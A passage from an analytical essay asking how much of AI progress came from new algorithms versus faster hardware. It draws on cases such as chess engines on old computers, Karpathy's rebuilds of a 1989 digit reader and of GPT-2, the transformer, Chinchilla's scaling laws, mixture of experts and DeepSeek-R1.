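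| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old programs solved 53 problems on the old computer. Replacing only the computer added 27 problems, and replacing only the programs added 41. Replacing both added 138, so about half of the improvement needed new programs and new hardware together. MapleSat19 was the weakest modern program on the old computer and the strongest on the new one, which suggests that its design suits modern machines.

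Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But they left out recent competition problems that were too large for the old computer, and programs that use many processors at once. Both omissions probably made modern programs look less dependent on modern machines than they are.

### Old networks on a graphics card

Old neural networks gained much more from new hardware than Grasp did. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) describe the plain network that set the 2010 record on the MNIST digits. They wanted to know whether such networks really failed with backpropagation or just needed more training, so they trained five on a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

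The smallest network had 1.3 million weights, trained for 23 hours and got 0.49% of the test digits wrong. The network that set the record had 12.1 million weights and trained for almost five days. It beat the previous best, from a more complicated method, by only four images out of 10,000. That margin could easily be luck, but an old method only has to match modern results to count as shelved.

Without the graphics card, training the best network would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues also estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. At that speed, the same training would have taken over ten years.

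Part of the method was newer, however. Before every pass through the training images, the program distorted them all in new ways, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. One kind of distortion, which imitates the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand, dated from 2003, so the full method had existed for only about seven years.

### Modern methods in a network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the opposite swap by rebuilding the digit reader that LeCun's team had trained with backpropagation in 1989, then adding newer methods. The original network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. It trained for three days on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits.

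| Version | Passes through the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's result in 1989 | 23 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rerun | 23 | 4.09% |
| Plus a modern way to measure error during training | 23 | 4.38% |
| Plus AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 3.59% |
| Plus random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Plus dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |
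| Original methods with 50,000 images | 100 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with 50,000 images | Not stated | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut the rerun's errors by about 60% without a larger network or more data. Karpathy estimated that the extra passes over the training data would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve. LeCun's team could presumably have waited that long, which suggests that these methods came later than the hardware required.

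More data also helped, even with the original methods. But 100 passes through 50,000 images involved about 30 times as many training examples as in 1989, which would have taken the Sun workstation about three months. A researcher with the extra images at the time would therefore also have wanted a faster computer.

Karpathy soon ran out of improvements. He tried a tiny transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, but it could not match the convolutional network at that size. Several other inventions made since 1989 help only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveler to 1989 would have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

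### Modern chess programs on old home computers

Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Kasparov on May 11, 1997, had 480 special chess chips (Hsu, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, 1999). In 2020, a chess enthusiast, Hippke, asked how much of that hardware a modern program would have needed.

Hippke imitated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, could examine before each move. He estimated that the program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 486 home computer from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he redid the estimate with speeds that people had measured on real old computers, which moved the date to 1997.

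The programs people had on their home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006. According to AI Impacts, that was also the year a program on the Swedish rating list first passed the best human rating, with Rybka 1.2 at 2,902 Elo points and Kasparov at 2,851. Home computers were therefore fast enough for world-class chess about nine years before the programs were good enough.

The nine years are approximate. Hippke allows for errors of "a factor of a few" in the speeds of the oldest machines, and his figures could support an earlier date. He lists a 1995 Pentium that examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 a move at 22.5 seconds each. He rates Stockfish at almost 3,000 points with that many positions.

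Old chess programs lose to new ones even on new computers. In Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, so the result could not show how large the gap was. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish and found that the 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version. Good home computers had become only about eight times faster, which closed between 30% and 50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on the rating scale.

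Running an old program on a new computer can give a very different estimate of software progress from running a new program on an old computer. Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) attributes the difference to programmers adapting software to the computers of their day as well as making it better. A new program on an old computer shows only the improvements that help at the old scale. An old program on a new computer is also at a disadvantage because nobody designed it for so much computing power.

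Later tests by Hippke fit this explanation. They suggest that a team with Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power used by the winner, Fritz. Hardware improved by far more than that over the next 20 years, so it looks more important than software for reaching the 1995 level of play. Software looks more important for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs could hardly have played that well on any realistic machine.

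Neural chess programs depend more on hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a neural network, lost strength faster than Stockfish on slow machines without graphics chips. It needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, and some old computers might not have had room for its network. Still, 3,000 points is well above Kasparov's rating, so a good home computer of the late 1990s could have run a neural program that beat the world champion, although nobody at the time could have trained its network.

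### GPT-2 for $73

Language models allow the same kind of comparison. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At $8 per chip per hour, that would have cost about $43,000. In Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), a program called nanochat matches GPT-2 after about three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At $24 an hour for all eight, that costs $73, or about 600 times less. Karpathy compared the models on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and nanochat scores 0.2585.

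Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the saving might divide.

| Source of the saving | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6 | Cheaper computing on newer chips |
| Learning methods | 5 | Changes to the network and to how it adjusts its weights |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | Programs that use a particular chip more fully |
| Data | 8 | Educational web pages instead of pages linked from Reddit |
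| All four multiplied | 600 | |

These factors are guesses, though the hardware figure has some basis, because computing per dollar has grown by about 30% a year, or about sixfold over seven years. Byrnes suggests the other three as numbers that would account for the rest, and says he didn't check them in detail. He uses them to support a wider argument that training methods have improved less than people think.

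Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) breaks down an earlier part of the fall in cost. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to using fewer FLOP, and the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to running the chips more efficiently. The hardware factor is larger than Byrnes's even though the period is shorter, but Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

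The cost then fell ninefold between 2024 and 2026. Both prices are for training on H100 chips, so cheaper hardware probably explains little of that drop. The comparison is imperfect because Karpathy judged the 2024 model by a different test. But training time has kept falling on the same chips, and Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports a nanochat run of 1.65 hours.

With Byrnes's guesses we can estimate the two missing parts of the swap. By "recipe" the table means the learning methods and the data.

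| | 2019 chips | 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | $43,000 | About $7,000 |
| 2026 recipe | About $1,100 | $73 |

The $73 figure includes the optimizations, but the $1,100 figure leaves them out because programmers wrote many of them for newer chips. If the guesses are roughly right, the old recipe would still cost about 100 times as much as nanochat on today's chips, so cheaper hardware alone doesn't explain the savings. In 2019, the new recipe could have matched GPT-2 for about a fortieth of the cost.

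The nanochat run might even have been affordable in 2012. It used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would have cost about $5,200 at the price Brown and Fogelson estimate for the Titan supercomputer. That is less than the cost of a modern research workstation with several good graphics cards. This figure holds only if the method would have run well on Titan's chips and someone had already collected and filtered the training text.

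### Running a method is easier than discovering it

Transformers can run on much older machines than Titan. In 2026, dbrll's *ATTN/11* trained a very small one on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The model learned to reverse sequences of digits using 32 kilobytes of memory. According to Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026), it reached perfect accuracy in 350 training steps, and daily.dev reports that this took five and a half minutes.

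Old computers could run a transformer, but not a trial large enough to show its advantages, so the swap doesn't show that the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, came about 40 years late. The programmer already knew that transformers worked, and built a prototype with modern software before moving it to the PDP-11. The program's task, reversing digits, is also easy without a neural network. A researcher who had stumbled on the design in 1975 would have had little reason to prefer it. Even at the scale of 1989, Karpathy's tiny transformer performed worse than the older design.

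Like the three-date test, a swap can fail to measure how long it takes to find a method. Suppose Karpathy had needed 100 attempts to find the changes that improved LeCun's network. At 90 seconds each, they would have taken two and a half hours on his laptop, compared with 300 days on the Sun workstation at three days each. He also had a list of methods that other people had tested, so he could skip most of the bad ideas.

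Stockfish raises the same problem. Its developers test changes by having versions of the program play many fast games. A thousand one-minute games take about 17 hours on a good home computer from 2021. By Hippke's measurements, a 1999 Pentium III was about 560 times slower, so it would have needed 13 months to examine as many positions. Christiano wanted chess comparisons to leave out any knowledge that programmers had gained with more computing than the old program's developers could have used. It is easy enough to leave out a stored table of endgames, but much harder to leave out thousands of small design choices that survived testing.

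The cost of searching doesn't always rule out an earlier discovery. Karpathy tests many of his ideas for nanochat on a smaller model that trains in about five minutes for around $2. If we undo Byrnes's factors for hardware and optimizations, such a trial would have cost about $30 in 2019. A thousand of them would have cost less than training GPT-2 once. So some of nanochat's improvements may have been late ideas in the full sense, because people could have both found and run them earlier.

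Small trials can mislead, though. Karpathy found that many of his ideas carried over to larger models but some did not, and he advises checking settings at full size. The first full-size check would have cost about $43,000 in 2019.

Running a new method on old hardware therefore shows only the earliest date when it could have worked. People may not have been able to discover it until much later. AI Impacts' proposal to have a modern researcher work on 1980s machines would have the same weakness, because the researcher would already know which ideas succeeded.

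In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, Christiano imagined a swap without that problem, in which graduate students from 1990 get the computers, data and ordinary software of 2017 but none of its AI research. He thought it plausible that 20 good students could nearly match the state of the art in several parts of machine learning within three years. If so, most of the missing methods were easy to find once people had the means to experiment. The test would be hard to run now, because anyone qualified to take part already knows the later research.

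## Where did transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models come from?

Developers of modern language models often recorded how much computation their experiments used, so we can date their advances more confidently than older ones and sometimes check whether a smaller computer would have been enough.

### The transformer

In 2014 the new neural translation programs used two recurrent networks. One read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a list of numbers, and the other turned that list into a translation. This worked badly for long sentences, because the list was the same length whether the sentence had ten words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck with a method called attention. Their program keeps a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before writing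 each word of the translation, it scores each source word's relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the lists. When it translates "the man" into French, for example, it can use both words to choose between "le", "la" and "l'".

Attention raised the program's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 on an English-to-French test, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, an older system not built around a neural network, scored 33.3, though the new program slightly beat it on sentences without rare words. Most training runs took four to five days on a single GPU, and the longest took ten and a half.

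The program still contained recurrent networks, which make poor use of a GPU because they must finish one word before starting the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer.

A transformer uses an operation called attention to combine information from the words in a sentence. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, which Vaswani and colleagues call a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get a set of scores, and divides them by the square root of the query's length, d, so that they don't grow too large. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, which the network uses to average the values. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.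 This is mostly two large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well. Each layer runs several of these operations side by side, and the network adds a signal for each word's position, because attention alone ignores word order.

For a sentence of n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, a self-attention layer takes about n²d operations and a recurrent layer takes about nd². With 50 words and lists of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for the self-attention layer and 13 million for the recurrent layer. The recurrent layer must also process the 50 words in order, while the self-attention layer can process them all at the same time.

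Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one took three and a half days. Their English-to-German results show how much computing they saved. An ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions are combined.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
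| Convolutional system, ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, smaller model | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger model | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The transformer seems to have arrived later than hardware required. At the price Brown and Fogelson estimate for the Titan supercomputer, training the smaller original model would have cost about $400 in 2012, and the larger one about $2,800. An even smaller trial might have been enough to show the transformer's advantage, since Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers beat LSTMs in runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would have cost about a dollar. Their transformers used some refinements from after 2017, but removing these made little difference to how the models scaled.

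The transformer came up to five years after affordable hardware was available, but only about a year after the last of the components it used. It needed attention, from 2014, and the shortcut connections that became standard after 2015. It also used layer normalization, a 2016 method for keeping the numbers inside a network in a steady range. People could have invented these components sooner too, but then the delay was spread over several ideas.

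Hardware also influenced what researchers looked for. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to reduce sequential computation, and they named three other recent designs with the same goal. If only sequential processors had existed, researchers would have had much less reason to replace recurrent networks. The three-date test shows when a method could run but not why researchers looked for it, so it misses this kind of influence.

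The team experimented a good deal. According to a note on each member's contributions, Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and new software from two other members greatly improved the results and sped up the research. This makes the verdict less certain, though all of the work used the hardware of an ordinary corporate laboratory.

The transformer's full value took longer to show. Bahdanau and colleagues had worried about the computation needed to compare every pair of words, but accepted it because most sentences have only 15 to 40 words. Later models read passages of a thousand words or more, where the comparisons matter most. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later words less accurately.

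### How Chinchilla corrected the first scaling laws

That team was mainly interested in how a model's performance depends on its size, its training text and its training compute. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. The choice of model size matters because, at the largest scale, a developer can usually do only one training run.

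For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The error fell along smooth power laws, and the best model size seemed to grow as compute to the power of 0.73. This implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. The models that followed were very large for the amount of text they used. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

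Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this rule with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each budget, and looked for the size with the lowest error. They also fitted a formula to the results:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little text. With fixed compute, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. At the best split, the effects of these two changes on the error cancel out, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best model size then grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, the power is 0.5, and model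 size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. If compute rises a thousandfold, the earlier exponent of 0.73 calls for a model 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much text, while an exponent of 0.5 calls for increasing both about 32-fold.

They tested their prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

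Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier mistake to two choices by Kaplan's team, which had used many very small models and the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The schedule lowered it gradually over about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended before the rate had finished falling and looked worse than they should have.

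The second explanation was mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original experiment and corrected it in steps, using more than 900 runs in all.

| Version of the experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also count the computing in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
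| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The table starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had partly corrected its published figure for unsuitable settings. Before that correction, its exponent was 0.88.

The warmup is an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team made it about 1.6 billion tokens long for every model, so a small model could reach its ideal stopping point before the warmup ended. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

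Leaving parts of the model out of the parameter count had a similar effect. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. By their formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters, but only about 3.5% of one with 1.5 billion. Leaving them out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the growth from small to large looks too steep. When Pearce and Song trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each, they got an exponent of 0.74 if they left the embeddings out of the count and 0.49 if they included them.

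These small experiments complicate the claim that the discovery needed a lot of computing. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the scale of the original study, and each of their scaling experiments used less than a thousandth of the compute that trained Gopher. Kaplan's team could therefore have found the right rule in 2020 with the computers it had.

But Porian, Pearce and their coauthors knew that two large studies disagreed, and which one had produced the better model. In 2020 there was no second study to give anyone reason to doubt the first. Larger runs helped by reducing the effect of the mistakes. As models grow, the embeddings become a small share of the model, a fixed warmup takes up less of the run, and the exact settings matter less. So Hoffmann and colleagues could get the right exponent even though they misjudged why the old one was wrong.

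This is the clearest case of compute-enabled experimentation among the advances here. More computing let researchers find the result without knowing where to look. A more careful team might have found it without the extra computing, but no team did.

The new rule works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers now often deliberately train on far more. This is inefficient by Chinchilla's standard, but it produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

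### Mixture of experts

A standard transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store much more without doing much more arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this design for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter, training it takes about an eighteenth of the computing that a standard model of the same total size would need, though a standard model that large might perform better.

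In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues proposed mixtures of experts, which divide a problem among specialists. Early versions generally ran every expert and blended the answers, which saved no computing. Later versions saved computing by skipping most of the experts, and the benefit was clear by 2017. Vaswani and colleagues published a comparison that year in which a mixture-of-experts system scored 26.0 on English-to-German translation, while Google's single recurrent system scored 24.6 with slightly more training compute.

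The wait was probably due more to memory than to arithmetic. All the experts have to stay in memory, even though most are idle at any moment. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which is more than eight Nvidia H100 chips can hold. Each card used to train AlexNet had 3 gigabytes. A researcher with one small card also had little reason to skip parts of a network, because any network that fitted on the card took fairly little compute to run in full.

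Mixture of experts is therefore a shelved algorithm, with a shelf time of about 26 years if the 1991 version counts as the same method. It also needed refinements before it worked well. Skarupke, in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, a survey of recent changes to language models, explains that ordinary backpropagation is not enough, because developers have to push the model to use all its experts during training. Developers also experimented with the number of experts and with how the router chooses among them. Some models use about 3% of their experts for each token, and others use 25%. Compute made much of this experimentation possible.

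Flawed scaling experiments may also have hurt the reputation of mixture-of-experts models. By 2021 researchers had built such models with more than a trillion parameters, but a 2022 study suggested that their advantage shrinks as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that this study, like Kaplan's team, had used a fixed number of training tokens and might have underestimated the benefit. Later estimates in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* show the advantage growing with compute.

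The method has since become common. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, according to *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview. When Skarupke was writing in January 2026, the biggest new open models were all mixtures of experts.

### Reasoning models

DeepSeek-V3 was also the starting point for one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. By 2022, researchers had found that language models do better on hard problems when prompted to work step by step. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 produced such steps without a special prompt, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* credits it with starting the trend. OpenAI kept the steps hidden, but DeepSeek published its method a few months later.

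The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied it to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a version of the model that had not yet learned from examples of good answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program checked the final result against the known solution, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. It did not judge the reasoning. The training algorithm then gave each answer an advantage:

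advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

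DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and the model produced about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. The answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to make the final R1.

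Little of the learning method was new. Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 backpropagation paper, published a basic rule of this kind in 1992. OpenAI introduced a more stable version, PPO, in 2017, and by 2022 developers were using it to train language models to give answers that people preferred. DeepSeek's version simplifies PPO by comparing answers within a group instead of using a second network to estimate how well the model is doing. Skarupke calls this a real improvement but a small step.

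The algorithm may have had to wait for good enough base models, which are models trained only to predict text. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all get the average score, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 tries. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, that chance is only 0.16%, and almost all the computing is wasted.

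DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models support this. The company tried to teach Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to reason, either by applying reinforcement learning directly or by training it to imitate answers that R1 had written, which is called distillation. Distillation worked better, and *DeepSeek-R1* concluded that the reasoning patterns that larger base models discover are crucial. In DeepSeek's tests, the distilled model beat o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, on every benchmark.

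A model with 32 billion parameters was therefore large enough to reason well, but much less able to discover how by trial and error. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the distilled model benefited from all the computing that went into R1, whose base model was about 20 times larger. Forethought also cites reports that performance under reinforcement learning levels off much lower in small models, but calls the evidence only suggestive.

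Developers might also have built reasoning models earlier if they had thought of the idea. A model that fails at competition problems may still get easier ones right a third of the time, so developers could have started with those. Skarupke writes that o1 served as an "existence proof", and that others followed quickly because many methods worked. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few months after o1. It presumably already had a suitable base model and enough chips, and o1 showed it that the approach worked.

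The speed of DeepSeek's success may be misleading. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek had more help than just knowing that the idea worked.

My best reading of the dates is that weak base models caused a delay of five years or more after PPO, and people caused a delay of no more than about two years. The basic ingredients, including step-by-step answers, were all in use by 2022, but that year's models were much weaker than DeepSeek-V3. Base models improved largely because developers trained them with more compute, so this shelved algorithm waited for hardware indirectly.

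It also needed data, specifically problems whose answers a program can check. Skarupke thinks much of the recent progress comes from finding good problems. For example, in the Olmo series of open models, the Olmo 2 report covered network design and training stability as well as data, while the Olmo 3 report was almost entirely about data, including problems for reinforcement learning.

### Were researchers short of computers or ideas?

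Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), recalled that around 2011 AI seemed to need better ideas more than better machines. If someone had offered him a computer ten times bigger, he wrote, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for." GPT-3 changed his mind in 2020 because it showed that a single kind of model would get better at many practical tasks if people made it larger, even without better algorithms.

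Karpathy's memory is good evidence of what researchers believed in 2011, but weaker evidence of what a bigger computer could have done. That year's traffic-sign contest and AlexNet in 2012 suggest that a bigger computer would have been very useful to someone who knew which old method to run on it. Most researchers didn't know, so they thought they lacked ideas rather than computing power.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later cofounded OpenAI, gave a different account in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could only demonstrate them at a scale too small to be convincing, whereas researchers can now test most ideas without the largest computers available. AlexNet used two GPUs. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two modern ones, and o1 was not the most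 compute-heavy project of its time. He argued that AI was therefore returning to an age of research, in which ideas would again be scarce.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem because they describe different periods. Sutskever describes a shortage of computing in the 1990s, while Karpathy describes a shortage of ideas around 2011, by which time GPUs had made much larger trials practical. They disagree more about the present. Karpathy thought in 2024 that the obvious use for a bigger computer was a bigger model. Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything.

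Patel raised the best objection to Sutskever's argument. He said the transformer became the standard design only as people tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without the compute that larger rivals had. Sutskever, who has a commercial interest in the answer, replied that his own company, SSI, had enough, since it had raised $3 billion and its rivals used much of their compute to serve customers. Patel noted that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

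Sutskever also counts only part of the computing in his examples. Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a base model that was itself expensive to train. The correction to the scaling laws doesn't fit his pattern, because it took hundreds of training runs and then one as large as Gopher's. His argument is strongest for the transformer, because a small team could see on one machine that the design was better.

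Skarupke found in January 2026 that open language models still had the same three kinds of component as the 2017 transformer, although people had improved almost every detail. He attributes recent progress to many small improvements in data, training methods, memory use and hardware. Such progress depends on being able to run many experiments, even if none of them is large.

The dates in this table are approximate, especially those for when a trial became affordable.

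| Advance | Published | Decisive trial affordable | Success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention in 2014, full design in 2017 | By about 2012 | 2017 | Late idea, by up to five years; GPUs influenced the design |
| Chinchilla's scaling law | 2022 | By 2020, with careful small runs | 2022 | Compute-enabled experimentation, though hindsight shows a cheaper route |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | About 2017 | 2017 in translation, 2021–24 in very large models | Shelved algorithm, with refinements from later experiments |
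| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1992; PPO in 2017 | Between 2022 and 2024, once base models were good enough | 2024 | Shelved algorithm, then possibly a late idea by up to two years |

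## How much of measured algorithmic progress comes from running known methods at larger scale?

Most estimates of how much computing better methods have saved for language models as a whole suggest very fast progress. These savings could have grown even if people weren't steadily finding better methods, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM may have increased as developers trained larger models.

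A method is scale-invariant if its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every level of training compute, and scale-dependent if the gain varies.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all of which measured how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English writing. They then adapted the formula that Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla, so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

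error = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

N and D still stand for parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a starting date. The rates at which parameters and text become more useful are g and h. If g is 0.5, for example, a billion parameters are as useful as 7.4 billion were four years earlier. Training compute is about 6ND, so the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls at the rate g + h. Ho and colleagues estimated that this compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

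Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often quote this as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but halving every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000-fold. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Over nine and a half years, their confidence interval gives a range from about 250-fold to 40 million-fold.

Their equation also assumes that a year of progress helps small and large models by the same factor. With this equation, the transformer's estimated gain is about 7-fold and barely changes between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP. They also tried versions with exponents that changed over time. These fitted almost as well, so the data could not rule out gains that depend on scale. They gave this as a reason to distrust the extrapolation.

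Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies another problem with the equation: it treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, but developers choose how much text to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods use less text because they can still beat their rivals, the models trained on the most text will tend to be built with the worst methods, and extra text will look less useful than it is. The equation will then attribute to the passage of time some improvement that came from more text.

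In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent for text is about 0.37, while Ho's team estimated about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole difference, true progress is about nine times slower than estimated. That would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, because the correction applies to the growth rate, not the total. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also go the other way if the developers with the most text have the best methods. In simulations where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias. Whitfill's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt the estimate than to lower it.

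### Looking for the gains in known methods

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing how much compute each version needed to train to the same error.

| Newer method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of well-tuned plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
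| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer response function for neurons | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying these separate gains overstated their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient by that calculation, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Removing one part from a system designed around it can exaggerate how much that part contributed. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

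In runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same error. For changes that were harder to test, the team used estimates from other research: factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives a gain of about 76-fold, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

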